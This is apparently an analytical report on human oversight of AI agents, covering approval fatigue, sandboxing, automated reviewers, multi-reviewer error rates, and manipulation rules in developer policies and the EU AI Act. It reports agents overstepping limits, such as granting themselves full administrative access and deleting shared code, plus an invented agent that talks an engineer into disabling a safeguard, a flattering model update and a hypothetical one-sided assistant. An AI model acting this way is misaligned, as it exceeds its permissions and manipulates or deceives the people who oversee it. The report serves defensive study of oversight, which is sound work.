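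The decline is consistent with habituation, although sessions with many requests may also have differed in other ways. The overall rate probably doesn't apply directly to ordinary work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, a safeguard that fails in more than 80 per cent of obvious cases would need to do far better in real use to be worth much.

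OpenAI reports that an automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1 per cent of requests to act outside the agent's permitted area, in a sample of requests that users had also approved. This mostly shows that the reviewer seldom blocked what users had allowed, and does not measure how carefully people read the requests.

### Permissions that need no approval

The simplest way to reduce the number of requests is to limit what the agent can do, then let it work freely within those limits. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by ordinary software, that determines which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. Low-risk work inside the sandbox goes ahead, and higher-risk actions stop for review.

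According to OpenAI's figures, its reviewer turned down 0.9 per cent of the requests it saw, or 0.07 per cent of all the agent's actions. If everything inside the sandbox went ahead, only about 8 per cent of actions needed review. When too many harmless actions need approval, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises organisations to fix the boundary first, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

Least privilege also protects against an agent that means no harm. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it. Giving the agent no power to grant that role would also have prevented this, without relying on anyone to notice the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends sandboxes and least-privilege access for agents.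 TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports a related principle of "least agency", which gives an agent only the autonomy that a bounded task needs.

The finance assistant, for example, could be allowed to draft payments but not send them, and the payment system could accept only accounts already on file. A false entry in the assistant's memory could then lead it to propose a bad payment, but not to send the money to a new account.

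Limiting an AI system's permissions doesn't stop it from giving bad advice. Velida built an assistant that answers questions about personal health records, and all 12 of its tools can only read data. The assistant can't delete a record, but it could still falsely tell someone that their sleep has improved and lead them to skip a doctor's appointment.

### Undoing mistakes and slowing them down

An action that someone can undo needs less checking beforehand. Anthropic lets its coding agent edit files inside a project without a safety check, because version control software lets users review the changes and restore the old version. Deleting shared copies of the code needs more checking, since the damage may be permanent and affect other people. The company's incident log includes a case where the agent deleted shared copies after misreading an instruction.

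People still have to notice when something needs to be undone. *Human-agent trust exploitation*, a lesson from the security software company Snyk, describes an invented case in which an agent recommends switching off a data-protection rule for two hours. A tired engineer approves, and nobody remembers to switch the rule back on. Two weeks later, thieves take customer records that the rule would have protected. If the permission had expired automatically after two hours, the rule would have come back on without anyone having to remember it.

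A designer can delay actions that can't be undone, such as sending money abroad or publishing a secret. The delay helps mainly by removing the false deadline and giving someone time to ask a colleague or hear from the real supplier. Waiting overnight probably won't weaken the persuasion itself much, since the political experiments found that persuasion fades over weeks or months. During the wait, either person should be able to cancel without explaining why, because an attacker can exploit the embarrassment of backing out.

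The agent also shouldn't be able to shorten the delay, because attackers will send urgent messages if that is enough to skip it.

A separate channel lets the person check the request during the delay. Suppose an email says that a supplier has changed its bank account. The finance worker should ring the number that the company recorded when it first hired the supplier, because whoever sent the email would confirm the change in a reply. For the same reason, an AI agent that reads the company's email shouldn't also supply the number to call or relay the supplier's answer.

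This test can fail if a fraudster has taken over the supplier's phone line or if the supplier itself is dishonest. But the attacker now has to control two routes instead of one, and persuading the finance worker is no longer enough.

### Evidence and the agent's account of it

A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is judging how well the agent writes. Snyk's lesson recommends one-click access to the original evidence, such as the logs or the policy itself. A busy person will often skip a check that takes 20 minutes, because the time is certain to be lost now, while the harm from trusting the agent is uncertain and comes later. Skipping a five-second check saves almost no time. Snyk also claims that looking at original evidence greatly reduces automation bias, but cites no experiment for this.

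The closest test is of an automated reviewer, a model that checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the checker so that they can't sway it towards a bad decision. The checker sees only the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. It was worse at catching unauthorised actions when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands. People may respond differently, and they can find a command hard to understand without an explanation. A person who needs one could read the command and its likely effects before the agent's reasons.

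The text of an approval request should also come from software that reads the actual action. If the agent writes "update supplier details", a reviewer may not realise that this changes the account that receives next month's payments. A form filled in by the payment system would show the old account, the new account and the amount.

Extra security information doesn't always make people more careful. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people who used compromised agents, found that warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because users took them as a sign of openness. It recommends interruptions that break people's concentration on the task but make checking easy. More than 90 per cent of those who had fallen for an attack said the experience had made them more cautious, although they may not act more cautiously in practice.

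Original evidence can also mislead if the agent chooses which parts to show. The analysts in the coin-flip trial had the data and still mostly followed the agent, so a reviewer also needs to see the options the agent did not choose.

### Fewer and weightier approvals

Reading evidence takes time, so a reviewer can do it properly only for a small number of requests. A reviewer who receives 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even with no other work. If permission limits and automatic checks reduce the number to ten, the same reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each and still have most of the day left.

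A good time for an AI agent to ask for approval is just before an action that has serious consequences and is hard to undo. The request should cover the whole decision. Tversky and Kahneman's paired bets showed that people can make a worse choice when they see its parts separately, and a series of small payments may look harmless until someone adds them up. But when one approval covers everything, people can miss a bad step in a long plan. A sensible compromise is for the agent to request approval for the whole plan, list the irreversible steps separately, and ask again if it departs from the plan.

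Fewer requests also make each one more unusual, which should slow habituation. But if dangerous requests remain very rare, reviewers may still learn to expect that every request is safe. An organisation can occasionally insert a harmless test request that reviewers ought to reject, as Anthropic's experiment did. This measures how many bad requests people catch, which the approval rate can't show. Managers should use the results to change the system rather than to punish reviewers who fail, which would repeat the mistake Adams and Sasse described.

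### What a second reviewer adds

For the most serious decisions, an organisation may require two approvals. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them misses 30 per cent of bad requests. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9 per cent.

Now suppose that 15 per cent of bad requests come with a text so persuasive that it fools both reviewers. Each still misses 30 per cent overall. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer misses one of the other bad requests. Then

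0.15 + 0.85*q* = 0.30, so *q* = 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.176.

If the reviewers' errors on these other requests are independent, the chance that both miss a bad request is

0.15 + 0.85*q*² ≈ 0.15 + 0.026 = 0.176, or about 17.6 per cent.

(The two results match only because the shared cause accounts for exactly half of each reviewer's misses.) Out of 1,000 bad requests, 176 get through instead of 90, although neither reviewer has become worse. The next table varies the share of bad requests that fool everyone and keeps each reviewer's miss rate at 30 per cent.

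| Bad requests that fool everyone | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| 15% | 30% | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If a shared cause makes every reviewer miss the same 15 per cent, adding a third reviewer helps little, and even 100 reviewers would miss at least 15 per cent. Removing the cause helps far more. If one of the two reviewers works from original evidence and never sees the persuasive text, that person misses 17.6 per cent and the pair misses 0.30 × 0.176, or about 5.3 per cent. This assumes that working without the text causes no new mistakes, which may be optimistic if the text also contained useful explanations. But even if that reviewer missed 30 per cent for unrelated reasons, the pair would miss only 9 per cent.

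So the reviewers should read different material, and preferably shouldn't share an AI model or a manager who is pressing them for an answer. As the diagnosis trial suggested, they should also decide before seeing each other's verdicts. In Snyk's terms, the agent that gives the advice shouldn't also have the authority to approve it, and whoever approves it shouldn't rely on how persuasively the agent argued for it.

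Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers allows a check on real decisions. The company also gave the dangerous commands to its automated reviewer. The table is based on the totals the company published.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

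The automated reviewer alone missed 116 commands. Adding these people would have reduced the misses only to 110, whereas about 100 commands would have got past both if their errors had been independent. That difference is larger than chance would easily explain. People refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the automated reviewer caught but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed, probably because some commands looked less dangerous to both. A person who mostly sees routine requests is therefore a poor backup for an automated check, even when the two have seen different material.

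A second reviewer can also make the first less careful, much as bystanders in the smoke experiment seemed to rely on one another. If each reviewer relaxes and misses 45 per cent, the pair misses 20 per cent even when their errors are independent, and about half of the expected gain is lost.

### The costs of extra checks

Every check takes time, including on the many legitimate requests. A company might have 10,000 payment requests a year, of which ten are fraudulent, and a first reviewer who misses 30 per cent of the frauds. A second review of five minutes per request would take about 833 hours a year. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second review would catch about two more frauds a year, which is roughly 400 hours of review for each. With the 15 per cent shared cause, it would take about 675 hours for each.

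Suppose instead that the company sends only 500 payments for a second review, chosen because they are large or go to a new account, and that these include eight of the ten frauds. The extra work falls to about 42 hours. If errors are independent, the second review catches 1.7 more frauds, at about 25 hours of extra work for each. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the benefit of choosing which decisions get a second review. The selection rule is the weak point, because an attacker who learns the size threshold will keep payments below it.

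Checks also block good actions. If two reviewers must both approve a request, and each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of sound ones, up to 10 per cent of sound requests fail. Checks on advice have a similar drawback, as the experiments on deciding first suggested, and it is greatest when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer. A hospital that delayed every recommendation from a good diagnostic system might harm more patients than it protected.

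The most serious drawback of the controls may be that they push people to bypass them, which can remove the protection entirely. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that constant requests for approval prevent developers from starting a large task and walking away, and that some switch the checks off. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Nearly half had written rules that approve commands in advance, and most of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost anything.

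Experience seems to increase this tendency. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports Anthropic data showing that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40 per cent as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small. These changes may reflect a move from approving each step to watching the work as a whole, rather than carelessness. That can be a better use of attention if users really are watching.

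The argument for replacing most approval requests with an automated reviewer is that a control people keep switched on can protect them better than a stricter one they avoid. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. This comparison is uncertain because a model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

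The automated reviewer also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9 to 30 per cent. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledges that people who carefully check every action might be worse off using it, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to critical systems. One developer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly uses automated review for all his own coding but checks each comment himself when the agent reviews a colleague's work.

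Any strict control also needs an emergency override, or people will find their own ways around it. A hospital can't wait until morning for permission to restore a failed system. The override should require a second person, expire within hours and leave a record that someone reads the next day. If staff use it every week, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow, and the organisation should fix that before attackers learn to get around the control by claiming an emergency.

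## What developers' policies and European law require

A company that buys an AI assistant can limit what the assistant can do, but it can't control how the developer trained it. For that it depends on the developer's policies and on the law. Some policies specify which abilities a developer tests for before releasing a model, and others how a model should treat the people it talks to.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

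In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for this danger if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to the point where additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

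An alert threshold, set slightly below the main one, is meant to give advance warning. A model that crosses it gets a closer assessment and usually extra safeguards. If a model reaches the main threshold, the company can't release it widely until an internal body has accepted a written argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. That body may consider whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, so one careless developer could lower the standard for the rest.

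The framework also recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, because a thief could remove its safeguards. It doesn't recommend stronger security, on the grounds that manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. The evidence on warnings and training only modestly supports the claim that society can defend itself.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. The company ran a smaller version of its covert-steering experiments, in which 610 people in the UK either talked to a model that was trying to persuade them or read cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but their influence didn't differ significantly, and neither model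 came near the alert threshold.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. With groups of this size, a difference of five percentage points between the models could easily have gone undetected. The study measured changes of opinion, petition signatures and donations, whereas the threshold concerns high-stakes settings. The report also doesn't give the alert threshold as a number, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model scored. Google DeepMind has kept up the practice. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an 11-page assessment against the manipulation threshold and testing by outside groups.

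### OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion elsewhere

OpenAI, by contrast, has dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, treated persuasion as one of four dangers to test for before release. Its highest risk level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

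OpenAI's main reason was that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. The first point is fair by that definition, since all the internet crime Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, with or without AI, cost about $21 billion. But the definition leaves out harm that is small in each case but large in total, which is the kind mass persuasion is most likely to do.

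Instead of tests before release, OpenAI relies on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would look for violations by monitoring how people use its models after release. These measures mostly target political uses and dishonest customers. They would do little about a shopping assistant that steers people towards a poor product, or a model that has learned to steer people without being told to.

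The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, its label for dangers that deserve study but don't yet meet the criteria. This seems the stronger criticism, because a developer can reasonably decide that persuasion shouldn't block a release today and still measure it to notice if that should change. thezvi also complained that other developers' frameworks left persuasion out. Google DeepMind added its threshold five months later, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities xAI assesses.

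### Rules for how models behave

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should act. Under the February 2025 version, since revised several times, models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and be objective by default. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and emphasising some viewpoints over others. A separate rule forbids helping anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or groups.

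Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses bias more explicitly. Claude may try to change someone's mind with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not with techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". Under the constitution, selective emphasis meant to create a false impression is deception, and Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant. The constitution's suggested test is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it was influencing them.

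Both documents rank the people a model answers to, with the developer first, then the business that builds a product on the model, then the user. Businesses can change many of the defaults, but Anthropic doesn't let them have Claude manipulate users against the users' own interests. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi points out that whoever is at the top of OpenAI's ranking can change all the other rules.

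These are targets that a model can fail to meet. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a "north star" for training and as something the public can use to criticise the company. The February 2025 version already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but two months later OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

### The AI Act's bans

Two of the bans in the European Union's AI Act concern manipulation. The first, in Article 5(1)(a), applies when four conditions are met.

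1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so materially distort their behaviour. Either the aim or the effect is enough.
3. Someone therefore makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

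The second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies whatever technique the system uses, but it too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Anchoring and framing work on nearly everyone, so a system that exploits them would normally be prohibited only if it met the conditions of the first ban.

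The bans apply to businesses that use a system and to those that sell it, even if nobody intended the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's guidelines on the bans, a system can pick up manipulative techniques from training on human feedback without its developer planning it.

The requirement of significant harm excludes much manipulation. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for leaving is manipulative, but keeping someone for an extra minute is not a significant harm. The Act's preamble does allow for harms that accumulate over time, though. The same conversation can be lawful or unlawful depending on the stakes. In the index-fund experiment, a chatbot persuaded people to choose a provider that took 9 per cent of the final value instead of 3, which cost them pennies. On a pension pot of €100,000,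 the same advice would cost about €6,000, which a court might well consider significant.

### Automation bias and the delayed duties

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming a cognitive bias. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them, and must enable that person to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the system's output.

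Awareness is a weak remedy on the evidence so far, because distrust of AI didn't reliably protect the analysts in the coin-flip trial. A provider could also satisfy the article's wording with a paragraph in the manual. The power to overrule the system matters more, but only if the overseer has enough time and evidence to use it. The article doesn't mention anchoring or confirmation bias, which can affect an overseer just as much.

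The duty also isn't in force yet. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU lawmakers adopted it in 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
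| Oversight of high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring (Article 14) | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (Article 14) | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

### The Code of Practice

The Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, because a fault in one of these models can spread to every product built on it. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

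That chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess for these models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect are a particular concern. Each signatory must set an acceptable level of risk in advance, test the model, reduce the risk if necessary, and report to the Commission's AI Office.

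OpenAI's own framework leaves out persuasion, but because the company signed the Code, it must still assess manipulation for the European market. Under the Code, developers set the acceptable level of risk themselves, so two companies could test similar models, reach different conclusions and both comply.

### An honest assistant that always takes one side

Suppose an assistant never lies, but whenever a decision has two defensible options, it argues for the same one and omits the case for the other, much as the agent did in the coin-flip trial.

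| Rule | Does it reach this assistant? |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Only if the model's influence could cause severe harm |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, if the agenda is the model's own |
| Anthropic's constitution | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Rarely |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Only in high-risk uses, and only through the overseer |
| Code of Practice | Only as part of a risk to many people or to important decisions |

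The behaviour rules come closest, since both treat one-sided emphasis as a possible fault. They are less clear when a business asks for the slant. A shop's assistant can presumably recommend the shop's own products, and a user who wants help preparing for a debate needs only one side. It is harder to judge a business that hides the slant from a user who thinks the advice is neutral. Anthropic's disclosure test would count against that, but nobody outside the company can enforce it.

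A case under Article 5 would fail on two of its three conditions. The assistant gives accurate reasons openly, which looks more like persuasion than a manipulative technique, although a hidden instruction to take sides makes that less certain. If both options are defensible, it is also hard to show that choosing one did significant harm. The third condition, that the person made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, is usually the hardest to prove, but a randomized trial could easily establish it here.

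Older consumer law may cover more cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from leaving out material information that an average consumer needs, if the omission is likely to change what the consumer buys. It doesn't require significant harm. An online shop whose assistant never mentioned a higher running cost could break this rule without saying anything false. The directive protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help the farming cooperative.

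### Process or outcome

These differences reflect a dispute about what makes influence wrong. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro distinguishes process harms, in which a model bypasses someone's reasoning, from outcome harms, such as lost money, injury or damage to democracy. The company's framework concentrates on outcome harms, while the developers' behaviour rules concentrate on process harms. Article 5 applies only where both are present, so it is the narrowest of the three.

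The argument for a process test is that bypassing people's judgement wrongs them, even if they end up no worse off. Such a test also lets a developer act before anyone is hurt. But it requires deciding which techniques count as manipulative, and the ones that are easy to list may not be the ones that work. The policy results of the covert-steering experiments suggest that a rule against manipulative cues could catch a model that shows such cues and miss an equally influential one that doesn't.

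A test based on outcomes avoids arguments about technique and does not restrict ordinary advertising. But it can miss harm that appears late, is spread thinly across many people, or is impossible to see. The people who got poor prices in Anthropic's market experiment could not have complained, because they didn't know their prices were poor. And when both options are defensible, there may be no bad outcome to find, even if the assistant has completely replaced the person's judgement.

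An auditor could test the one-sided assistant's process more exactly by giving it the same decision many times, varying the order and wording of the options, and recording which one it recommends and whether it explains the other. Leaving out the alternative would be a fault, but a steady preference wouldn't be in itself, since one option may be slightly better. The auditor could establish the omission from the transcripts alone, without proving that anyone was harmed or guessing what the model intended.
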